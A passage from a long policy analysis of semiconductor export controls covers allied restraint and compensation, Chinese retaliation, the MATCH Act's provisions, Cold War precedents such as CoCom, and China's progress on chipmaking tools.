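The nearest real case is the Dutch block on sales to China of EUV machines, which only ASML makes. The Dutch government received no publicly known payment for blocking them, which suggests that it put a high value on the security gain or on good relations with the United States. The sales had also not yet begun, and giving them up is easier than ending a business that already employs people.

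### How China can raise the price

Retaliation makes restraint less valuable. In the example, the penalty of 8 leaves joint restraint worth only 1 more to each country than selling alone. If retaliation lowers the value of joint restraint by 2, from 12 to 10, the agreement breaks down, because a country that sells alone still gets 11 after the penalty.

Japan has faced this kind of pressure in 2026, though mostly for another reason. China now requires importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to lay down thin films of silicon, to pay customs cash deposits of up to 99.2%. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 8 September and applies to Shin-Etsu Chemical and Denal Silane, among others. China's commerce ministry says the Japanese firms sold the gas too cheaply and harmed Chinese producers. The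 deposits are provisional until the ministry makes a final ruling.

Japan leads in the ultrapure form of the gas, so the import charge will hurt Chinese chipmakers too if they have no other source. Otherwise, Japanese firms will lose the sales, much as they lost hydrogen fluoride sales in South Korea. The charge also gives Chinese chemical firms time to improve their product.

In June, China had also put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). The lists concern Chinese exports of dual-use goods, and the government cited national security. In 2019, Japan removed South Korea as a whole from a list of trusted buyers. China instead singled out particular organisations, which lets it apply pressure without disrupting trade with all of Japan.

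The timing suggests that China was responding to Japan's position on Taiwan more than to chip controls. Relations had been bad since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against the island. China may also have welcomed a chance to retaliate for Japan's machine controls, but there is no direct evidence of this. The motive may not matter much to a Japanese official considering a new control, because China has shown that it can quickly find Japanese firms to hurt.

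The Netherlands had a more direct lesson from Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes simple, older chips for cars and other products. In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed company. The Dutch government then took control of Nexperia, partly because of American pressure connected with that rule, according to CSIS. China halted exports of Nexperia's chips, and the shortage shut down Honda's factories in Mexico.

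The chips were cheap, but carmakers could not replace them quickly, and factories stopped. South Korean chipmakers had feared the same thing in 2019 because of Japan's licensing rule, but their factories kept running.

The Dutch had little control over the settlement. Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026) reports that Beijing agreed in late October to resume the exports after trade talks between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. The United States also postponed its ownership rule. The Netherlands had taken a risk partly for the United States, but relief depended on a bargain between the two larger powers. The Dutch government would have reason to ask what protection comes with the next American request.

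None of these three cases was a straightforward response to a control on chipmaking machines, so the evidence that China would retaliate against one is indirect. CSIS points to China's past restrictions on critical minerals and to its April 2026 regulations, which brought its export controls and anti-sanctions rules into one framework. CSIS expects retaliation to reach European technology and consumer goods companies that sell no chip equipment. If so, even full compensation for ASML would not cover the losses of other Dutch firms.

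### Paying allies to hold back

Compensation could remove the dilemma. In the example, paying 8 to any country that stops, whatever the other does, raises the value of stopping from 12 to 20 if the other country also stops, and from 3 to 11 if it sells. Selling is worth 19 and 10 in those cases, so each government does better by stopping and doesn't have to trust the other. Paying both countries would cost someone 16 a year. The two countries could get the same result without an outside payer if each put 8 into a fund and forfeited it by selling.

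A toolmaker's losses from export controls are hard to measure. Tokyo Electron's China sales are falling partly because Chinese competitors are improving, but a company seeking compensation would have an incentive to blame the controls. Voters might also object to compensating a firm as profitable as ASML, which earned €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

The House committee proposes less direct rewards, such as lower tariffs on Dutch and Japanese chip equipment and joint investment in the industry. Unlike a general trade deal, lower equipment tariffs would at least help the firms that give up sales. But the offer is worth less if the United States had raised those tariffs itself, and a later president could raise them again. Joint investment is a more credible promise because it is harder to take back once a laboratory or factory exists.

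### Finding customers elsewhere

Some toolmakers have played down the need for compensation. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China could not expand, the demand would remain and "the fabs would be built somewhere else". He expected at most a temporary setback. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said much the same about his own customers.

Results in 2026 seem to support them. ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter even as its China share fell. Its customers kept raising their forecasts, although it already planned to expand capacity by 30% in 2027 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). Tokyo Electron's finance director told Nikkei that equipment for advanced chips would grow to nearly 40% of sales and make up for the decline in China (TrendForce, *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40%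 by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown*, 2025). In October 2026 the company forecast an 87% rise in annual operating profit, to 1.17 trillion yen (Reuters, *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns*, 2026).

But these orders came from the AI boom, not from factories that moved out of China. A toolmaker with spare capacity could have served both sets of customers, so the new orders would not replace the lost sales. The committee's own figures also weaken Wennink's argument. State-owned companies provided 69% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, and if China cannot build a factory that depends on its subsidies, companies elsewhere may not build one in its place.

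The boom reduces the cost of restraint if toolmakers cannot meet all their orders. Suppose each supplier in the example can make only 10 machines a year and can sell 8 of them elsewhere if it leaves the target market. Stopping is worth 20 to a country if the other country also stops and 11 if it does not. Selling is worth only 13 and 10 in the same two cases, because a supplier at full capacity cannot fill the other's orders. Each country does better by stopping whatever the other does, even without a penalty or payment.

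Allied governments can agree on controls at the lowest cost while demand is high, and those agreements are most likely to come under strain in the next slump. New customers also don't fully replace Chinese ones, because AI chipmakers want EUV machines while China buys DUV machines, and the same production lines do not make both. No government has promised to buy the machines left unsold, and a guarantee that pays out only in a slump would be cheap to offer now.

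### Equal sacrifice

The House committee wrote that toolmakers in all allied countries should bear the short-term pain equally, but the allies could disagree over what to measure. By the latest figures, Lam depends on China more than ASML does, so an equal percentage cut in Chinese sales would cost Lam a larger share of its revenue. The same restrictions on sales to named Chinese factories would cost Tokyo Electron and ASML more, because they sell more to the companies that American firms need a licence to supply.

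The committee's principle also covers only toolmakers, not American chip designers, although Nvidia is now allowed to sell its H200 to selected Chinese customers. The American government takes a quarter of that revenue and could use it to help pay allied toolmakers, but nothing obliges it to do so.

The chip sales might also make machine controls less useful. In the example, joint restraint is worthwhile only because its security value of 12 exceeds the 10 in lost sales. If the target can buy finished chips from one of the allies, denying it machines may be worth less. If the security value fell to 9, both countries would do better to keep selling, and no penalty on a lone seller would change that.

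American officials could answer that chips wear out while factories keep producing, so selling chips but withholding machines keeps China dependent. If so, the value of machine controls may not fall. But the Netherlands and Japan would still give up their own sales to protect a market in which Nvidia earns the profit. They could reasonably ask for a limit on chip sales, or a share of the proceeds, before agreeing to more controls.

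## Can the United States compel its allies, or must they agree?

The United States can probably force Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to give up most sales to advanced Chinese factories, because their machines contain American parts or chips made with American tools. It has less power over the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose officials would have to check exports and share what they learn. The MATCH Act, which congressional leaders had agreed by December 2026 to attach to the annual defence bill, would test both kinds of power. It would give allies 150 days to adopt American limits on chipmaking machines, after which the United States would apply the limits to allied exporters itself.

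### How an American rule reaches a Dutch machine

Suppose ASML wants to ship a lithography machine from its plant in Veldhoven to a factory in Shanghai. No American company is a party to the sale, and the machine never enters the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still claim authority over it in two ways.

The older way to extend American rules to a foreign product is to measure its American content. A product bound for China normally falls under those rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. In 2023 BIS lowered the threshold to zero for certain DUV machines going to advanced Chinese factories, so one controlled American part is enough.

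The other way is the foreign direct product rule, which the Commerce Department introduced in 1959. The basic version covers foreign goods made directly from American technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment came from that technology. The department wrote a stricter version against Huawei in 2020 and another for chipmaking machines in December 2024. The newest version also covers a machine that contains a chip from a factory with American equipment. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA supply nearly all modern chip factories, so a few ordinary chips on a circuit board can bring the whole machine under American authority.

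But the 2024 version exempts exporters in 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, so ASML generally needs only a Dutch licence. The United States grants that exemption, and the MATCH Act would override it for any government that failed to align its export controls with American ones.

American officials cannot inspect a Dutch plant without Dutch consent, so the rule works only if a foreign firm fears losing something in the United States. TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, one of its largest customers, within days of the 2020 rule and ended shipments that September. The disk-drive maker Seagate kept supplying Huawei and agreed in 2023 to pay a $300 million penalty. ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego, so BIS could block their export without claiming any authority over the finished machine.

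### What the MATCH Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) dates from 2 April 2026, and the U.S. Senate's version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), dates from 13 April. Each had sponsors from both parties.

Under either version, officials from the Commerce and State Departments would have 60 days to list the machines and components that China and a few other "countries of concern" cannot match. Under the Senate's test, Chinese toolmakers would match a machine only if they could meet 75% of demand from those countries, with machines that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use as the market leader's. Some machines would go on the list regardless, including every immersion DUV lithography machine and the tools that etch and fill the vertical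 connections in stacked memory.

The bill's sponsors want "countrywide controls" on listed machines, under which exporters would need a licence for any destination in China and officials would refuse it as a matter of policy. The Dutch order already requires a licence for most immersion machines, but Dutch officials can approve sales. Both versions of the bill tie the comparison with Chinese machines to the date the act becomes law. Read literally, this wording could keep a machine on the list after Chinese firms had caught up, and allied firms would then be giving up sales for little gain.

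A second list would name factories, including Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips and every plant belonging to SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, whether advanced or not. It would also include Chinese toolmakers. Allies would have to refuse these plants almost anything that American law can reach, including equipment on no control list. The definition also covers companies that have a joint venture or collaboration agreement with a listed firm, so the factories of a European chipmaker that develops products with Hua Hong might be covered.

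The rules on servicing could hurt Chinese factories sooner than the end of new sales, because the factories already own many allied machines. The sponsors define servicing to include repairs, software updates, remote troubleshooting and training. If an ally did not align with the American rules, its engineers would need an American licence to service machines in the listed factories, and American officials would normally refuse it.

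Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing factories in China would be exempt from the countrywide controls as long as they remained foreign-owned. But the two firms would still need yearly American approvals, because the senators left the Commerce Department's existing powers unchanged.

Diplomacy would begin on the day the act took effect. By day 150, the United States would have to apply the same controls to its own toolmakers, and officials would have to report whether each ally had aligned. The House version would then require officials to issue rules against every ally listed as not having aligned. The Senate version would first require them to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm American security. An administration unwilling to certify this could miss the deadline, and the Senate version sets no penalty for doing so.

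Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the defence and energy secretaries agreed. They would have to show that the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and explain how they were preventing Chinese firms from stockpiling in the meantime.

Those deadlines are tight by past standards. Japan's machine controls took effect about 177 days after the January 2023 understanding, and the Dutch controls after about 217. Both governments would have missed the 150-day deadline but met the extended 240-day one.

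| | House version, 2 April 2026 | Senate version, 13 April 2026 | Version reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 150 days | 150 days |
| Extension | Once, up to 90 days | Once, up to 90 days | No public text |
| Trigger for American action | An ally has not adopted the controls | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed | No public text |
| Servicing by firms in countries that do not align | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused | Licence required |
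| Expiry | After five years | None | No public text |

### The bill's status on 5 December 2026

The MATCH Act was not yet law on 5 December, but it was close to passing as part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on moves to add it to the defence bill with two other export-control measures. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee.

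Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, removing the last major obstacle (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, cites a Bloomberg report that the combined text could appear within days. The vote would follow in mid-December, and the act has almost no chance of failing while it stays in the defence bill, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026). If the president signed the bill on 20 December, the 150 days would end on 19 May 2027, and a full extension would run to 17 August.

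Negotiators appear to have softened the rules on servicing. Faisal writes that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, rather than face an outright ban. But the April versions also relied on licences, with a policy of refusing them. So the negotiators probably changed that policy, and the change's value to ASML depends on how often American officials would grant licences.

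### The case for compulsion

*美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that Senator Pete Ricketts, the Senate bill's lead sponsor, argues that keeping advanced machines out of China is necessary to hold back its chip industry. Supporters can point out that allied firms have sold to and serviced Chinese factories when American firms could not. Voluntary alignment has also been slow, as Japan and the Netherlands imposed their machine controls many months after the United States did.

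The bill would also give the president less to bargain with, because it would write the export controls into law. A president can now loosen a control in exchange for something else, as Trump did with Nvidia's H200. This may be one reason the administration has kept its distance from the bill. A senior European official told reporters that when Europeans complained, the White House described the bill as Congress's own initiative.

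A threat can also help bring about an agreement. The Commerce Department could lift its controls on an ally that later adopted equivalent ones. The senators wrote that a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" would be the best and most sustainable path. They did not fund any incentives, though, and asked only for a briefing on them after 90 days.

### Why European governments object

The Dutch government has not ruled out stricter controls, but its main complaint is about who would decide on them. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had already raised his concerns with the American commerce secretary and members of Congress (The Standard, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*).

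Dutch pressure grew as the vote came closer. On 26 November, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill infringed Dutch sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026). The same day, the lower house asked Congress not to pass it "in this form" (Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026)). It then decided to write directly to American lawmakers, which parliaments seldom do (Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026)). On 4 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten said his cabinet would write too. He called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026)).

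Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML and the bill covers components as well as machines. Zeiss warned that European technology firms would bear a disproportionate burden.

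The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that there was no leakage from Europe. Members of Congress see leakage in European sales because the two sides apply different rules. A Dutch sale to a Chinese factory on the American Entity List may be legal under Dutch law, so better enforcement in Europe would not settle the disagreement.

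IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, nearly all of its current sales in China. 葉 cites a much smaller estimate from JPMorgan, a 10% cut in ASML's expected revenue for 2028. If China still provided about 20% of sales that year, ASML would lose roughly half of its Chinese business. The estimates may differ because of their assumptions about servicing and older machines outside the immersion category.

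The public fight may also make a voluntary agreement harder. Dutch ministers might have accepted tighter controls in private, but their parliament has now formally asked Congress to stop, so any later concession would look like giving in.

### Japan and South Korea

Unlike the Netherlands, neither Japan nor South Korea appears to have campaigned publicly against the bill. Japan has as much reason as the Netherlands to object on principle, and 葉 lists Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon among the firms the bill would affect. But Tokyo Electron competes directly with American toolmakers, which the bill would restrict too. Japan also has a reason to object quietly, because it depends on American military support while China is putting pressure on it over Taiwan.

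South Korea's interests are mixed. The bill would protect existing South Korean factories in China from its broadest controls and would make it harder for CXMT to build high-bandwidth memory. But the bill defines an allied supplier as any friendly country that makes a listed machine. If officials listed a machine that South Korean firms make, South Korea's government would face the same 150-day deadline. It would have less experience than the Dutch or Japanese governments because it has no separate controls on machines like theirs.

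### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

The United States tried to bind European firms in much the same way in the early 1980s. West European companies had contracts to supply pipe, turbines and compressors for a pipeline to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe, and several of them relied on designs and parts from the American company General Electric. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan stopped American firms from supplying the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American technology under licence, even for contracts already signed.

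European governments ordered their companies to disobey the American rule. France compelled Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan firm, to deliver its compressors, and Britain used a 1980 law against foreign interference in trade to compel its own companies. The United States responded by denying American goods or technology to the firms that shipped. In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, another American-owned company, to deliver equipment for the Soviet Union that the rule forbade. The judge found that the rule lacked a sufficient basis in international law.

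Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, after less than five months, and said the allies had agreed to work out a common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc. France immediately denied having agreed to this. The pipeline went ahead and began carrying gas to Western Europe in 1984. In May 1983, however, ministers of the International Energy Agency agreed to avoid undue dependence on any single gas supplier, a weaker commitment than Reagan had originally demanded.

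ASML would probably find American pressure harder to resist than the European firms in the pipeline dispute did. The pipeline was a single project, and several of those firms already had the American parts they needed for their first deliveries. ASML needs American light sources and software for every new machine, and many of its most important customers build factories in the United States. European law offers little protection. Since 1996 the EU has had a "blocking statute" that forbids its companies to obey certain American sanctions, but many large European firms left Iran in 2018 anyway.

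The EU has since adopted a stronger law, which since 2023 has allowed it to retaliate against countries that use trade measures to force its policy choices. Retaliation could raise the economic cost to the United States of compelling compliance without making it safer for ASML to disobey.

### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg case

The Western allies also had long experience of controlling exports by agreement. CoCom, their Cold War export control committee, began work in Paris in 1950 without a treaty. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could veto it.

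The United States had some power to compel its allies. Under a 1951 law, it could cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, though presidents waived the penalty and never applied it in full. The committee also limited the United States, because American firms needed exceptions too. By the late 1970s, the United States was requesting more of them than any other member.

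CoCom left enforcement to each government, and Japan's enforcement failed in the early 1980s. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard large computer-controlled machines that could cut submarine propellers. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controllers. The exporters obtained Japanese approval by describing the machines as simpler models. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in late 1985, but Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial.

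After the scandal broke in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. A Tokyo court gave two Toshiba Machine managers suspended sentences. The Senate voted to ban all Toshiba imports for at least two years, but the law that passed in 1988 limited the import ban largely to Toshiba Machine and barred Toshiba from most American government contracts for three years. Japan raised the maximum prison term for illegal exports and hired more licensing staff. Experts still dispute how much the machines helped to make Soviet submarines quieter, since Soviet designers had begun that work before the machines arrived.

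American pressure worked much better in the Toshiba Machine case than in 1982. Japan had helped to write the rule that Toshiba Machine broke, so the Japanese government could punish the company without accepting that another country made its laws. In 1982 European governments had never agreed to the American rule and considered their companies' contracts lawful. The MATCH Act falls between the two cases. The Dutch and Japanese governments agree that China should not have the most advanced machines, but they do not accept countrywide refusals for older ones or a general ban on servicing. Their officials would therefore have good reason to enforce the controls they accept, but little reason to look hard for breaches of the others.

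### Would the allies design out American parts?

South Korean chipmakers reduced their use of Japanese hydrogen fluoride after Japan showed that it could delay supplies. European and Japanese toolmakers could likewise respond to American compulsion by replacing American parts.

In 1999 the United States placed commercial satellites and their parts under its arms export rules, which made it almost impossible to launch a satellite with American parts on a Chinese rocket. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, responded by building satellites without the restricted parts, and China launched several of them. American satellite makers complained that they were losing business, and in 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to ordinary export controls. But avoiding American parts had proved difficult. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay $8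 million over charges that included unauthorised exports of components, and Thales Alenia Space stopped offering its line of satellites free of restricted parts.

Neither ASML nor Tokyo Electron is known to be removing American parts from its machines on a large scale, and the American rules discourage partial efforts. Under the 25% threshold, a firm whose machine was 30% American could escape the rules by replacing a few parts. But the MATCH Act's definition covers any machine that contains American parts or a chip made with American tools, so a firm that replaced 90% of its American parts would still be covered.

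Complete removal would take many years. Gigaphoton, a Japanese firm, already makes DUV light sources that compete with Cymer's, but only Cymer makes an EUV light source good enough for mass production. ASML would also need chips from factories without any American equipment, and hardly any such factories make modern chips. Compared with the materials in the 2019 dispute, the DUV light source is closer to hydrogen fluoride, and the EUV source is closer to EUV photoresist.

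European governments are nevertheless talking more about depending less on others. On 2 December, the day Jetten attacked the bill in Paris, he and President Emmanuel Macron hosted the first summit of the Tech Creators Coalition, whose founders include ASML, Siemens and Airbus. Dagblad010 reports that the meeting was meant to bring new investment in European technology. The EU wanted independence before the MATCH Act, so the summit is weak evidence of a reaction to it. But the coalition would give a government that wanted to replace American parts an existing group of companies to work with.

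### What agreement would have changed in 2019

Whether the United States compels its allies or reaches an agreement with them, the main purpose is to keep goods out of China. The allies also need some assurance that they will not use the same controls on each other, as Japan did on South Korea. The MATCH Act would not provide that assurance, because it would let the United States stop a Japanese firm from selling but not order it to sell. It would not have helped South Korea get hydrogen fluoride from Japan in July 2019.

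A new CoCom would have helped only if its rules also covered trade between members. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Barack Obama, and the researcher Emily Weinstein proposed a successor in 2022, made up of countries with similar aims towards China and Russia. CoCom could stop members from selling to the Soviet bloc but did not oblige them to supply one another. In its last years, however, its members were working towards licence-free trade among countries that met a common standard of enforcement. If Japan and South Korea had belonged to a body with that rule in 2019, Japan would have had to persuade the other members that South Korea fell below the standard. It would at least have had to show them the "improper cases" it never described in public.

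Equal membership would also constrain the United States, because the other members could veto American sales. The Dutch, for example, could have objected to sales of the H200. The current package in Congress goes some way towards equal treatment but would not give the allies a vote. Faisal reports that, alongside the MATCH Act, the package would stop sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. But Congress alone would decide whether to renew that ban, while the allies would remain bound by the limits on their machines.

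A pledge among allies not to restrict supplies to each other would address the 2019 problem directly, but its wording would matter. Japan and the United States made a narrow promise of this kind in March 2023, when they agreed not to tax exports of critical minerals to each other. A ban on export taxes would not have covered Japan's 2019 restrictions, which used licensing. Any broader pledge would need an exception for real security risks, and Japan would have claimed that exception in 2019, as it claimed one at the WTO.

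A rule about notice would be easier to enforce than one about motives, because nobody would have to prove why a government had acted. Japan gave three days' warning in July 2019, and exporters of hydrogen fluoride then waited months for their first licences. The rule could require members to give 180 days' notice and keep existing bulk licences in force during that period. With notice given on 1 July, exporters could have kept using those licences until 28 December, four days after Japan approved Morita Chemical's liquid hydrogen fluoride. A government with evidence that a particular customer was smuggling could still stop sales to that customer at once.

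The pledge could also include help for members that lose their supplies. Members of the International Energy Agency hold emergency oil stocks for this purpose, but photoresist spoils within months and hydrogen fluoride is dangerous to store. Paying chipmakers to test a second supplier before they need one would be more useful. In 2019 Samsung had a second supplier of EUV photoresist in Belgium, and none of its factories had to stop.

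## Do controls push China to build its own supply?

Export controls have probably helped Chinese firms replace foreign products that they could already nearly make, such as etching machines, because chipmakers who feared losing their foreign suppliers began to buy from local ones. The controls have done much less to produce Chinese lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because these already have eager customers and the obstacle is engineering. The effect of the controls is also hard to isolate, because China had planned to replace foreign chipmaking machines years before other countries restricted them.

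### The case that controls defeat themselves

Without controls, a Chinese chipmaker buys the best machine it can get, which is usually foreign. A control takes that machine away, or makes the chipmaker doubt that it can get the next one, so it tries a Chinese machine instead. The Chinese supplier then earns money and learns from seeing its machine used in a working factory. Eventually China no longer needs the foreign machine, and the allies have lost both the sales and the power to withhold the machines. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, claimed in the headline of Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs* (2026) that restrictions "only lead to stronger China". State media have an interest in discouraging new controls, but Western critics make the same argument.

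The argument that controls backfire by pushing China to build its own supply depends on four premises. China has to try harder than it would have without controls, and Chinese suppliers have to win orders they would otherwise have lost. Those orders then have to lead to good products, and the gain has to outweigh what China loses by going without foreign goods in the meantime.

The premise that controls prompt China's effort to build its own supply is weak, because the Chinese government was already trying hard before the controls began. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen cites a September 2015 roadmap for Made in China 2025, the country's main industrial plan. It called for Chinese firms to supply 30% of the machines for 20- to 14-nanometre chips by 2025, and for Chinese-made immersion DUV lithography machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The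 United States began its current series of chip controls only in April 2018, when it cut off the telecoms firm ZTE.

The premise about orders is stronger. Chinese chipmakers were reluctant to buy local machines, despite heavy state support since 2014. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, estimate that these machines had only 10% to 15% of the Chinese market before the allies tightened controls. Fear of controls changed some buyers' minds early. According to Allen, the memory maker YMTC started a campaign to remove American products from its supply chain in 2019, before any significant American control applied to it. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign full time.

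### What Chinese firms could make in 2026

Chinese firms now supply most of the AI processors sold in China. According to 中金在线's *AI芯片行业* (2026), the research firm IDC counted 991,000 GPU accelerators shipped there in the first half of 2026 and put the Chinese share above 60%. But the total had fallen by more than a quarter in a year, so the share rose partly because Nvidia sold less. Sixty per cent of 991,000 is about 595,000 processors, which would have been only 44% of the larger market a year earlier.

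The quality of Chinese chips is harder to establish. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches 60% to 70% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, when running language models, and about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's newer B300 in low-precision arithmetic. These trade-press figures are rough, but they fit with the finding in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) that Nvidia still leads in frontier training.

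Chinese chip design is moving quickly. Huawei expects its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of its original plan (Ma 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*). But Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that a shortage of advanced production lines constrains China more immediately than design does. According to 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, Huawei has 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 and Cambricon has 11%, which leaves 46% for all other companies.

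Chinese AI chipmakers are also short of HBM. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites an October Reuters report that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its chips were usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix, so CXMT would have to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips to get the same number of usable ones. One source said the product performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. Some Chinese firms buy foreign HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price. In September, Huawei, Cambricon and two others raised their processor prices by 20% to 50%. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume by late November. Huawei was selling processors with its own brand of HBM but had not named the manufacturer.

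In July 2026, the Shanghai company Aishengna delivered its first five immersion DUV lithography machines, and chip factories began testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), citing The Information, names SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers for Chinese-made machines. ASML's shares fell by more than 7% in a day. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. The forecast could still prove right, since *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

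EUV is much further off. Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen reportedly built a prototype with parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand, but James notes that it has not made any chips. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes a separate 15 W prototype of the light source alone, from a Shanghai start-up. ASML's production machines have light sources of several hundred watts, and a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. Li puts the Chinese source three to five years from mass production.

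Public information is scarcest for photoresist. Zhejiang province listed it in January 2026 among the products it wants to develop within five years, and TrendForce reported in 2025 that China was aiming for 40% self-sufficiency, but neither target shows how much China produces. Developers of EUV photoresist in China have nowhere to test it, because no chip factory there has an EUV machine.

### Etching machines and a confusion over percentages

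Chinese firms have gained most in etching, cleaning and deposition machines. According to the research firm MIR, their share of the etching machines bought in China rose from 10% by value in 2021 to 37% in 2025, and their share of cleaning machines rose from 23% to 30%. The etching specialist AMEC increased its revenue more than fivefold between 2020 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Piotech, which makes deposition machines, increased its revenue about 13-fold.

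Published estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share in China, across all types of chipmaking machine, range from about 10% to 35%, mostly because they measure different things. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) gives two figures from the Chinese research firm JW Insights. Chinese toolmakers received 23% of the money that chipmakers in China spent on new machines, but made 35% of the machines installed. If both figures cover the same machines, the average Chinese machine cost slightly more than half as much as the average foreign one.

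| What the figure measures | Earlier share | Share in 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of all machines bought in China | 9.6% (2023) | no figure | Allen |
| Value of all machines bought in China | no figure | 23% | JW Insights |
| Value of wafer-processing machines bought in China | 10% (2021) | 21% | MIR |
| Number of machines installed in China | 25% (2024) | 35% | Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* |
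| World sales of etching and cleaning machines | no figure | 10.2% | CSET |
| World sales of lithography machines | no figure | 0.2% | CSET |

The last two rows come from *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their figures are lower because Chinese toolmakers sell mainly at home.

Shivakumar and colleagues appear to mix these measures. They compare a market share of 10% to 15% before the controls, which looks like a share by value, with one that rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, which matches the count of installed machines. On MIR's consistent measure, the share doubled in four years, which is still fast. Shivakumar and colleagues also write that 35% beats the Made in China 2025 target of 30%, but that target covered machines for 20- to 14-nanometre chips, and most of the Chinese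 machines sold are for older kinds of chip.

Winning orders has not made the toolmakers very profitable. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) examined the accounts of ten listed firms for the first half of 2026. Nine of them increased revenue by 13.9% to 49.1%, but their gross margins mostly did not improve. An analyst at the investment bank Needham blamed local firms for undercutting one another. Low margins leave less money for research, although a state determined to have these firms can make up the difference.

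### Advanced chips from older machines

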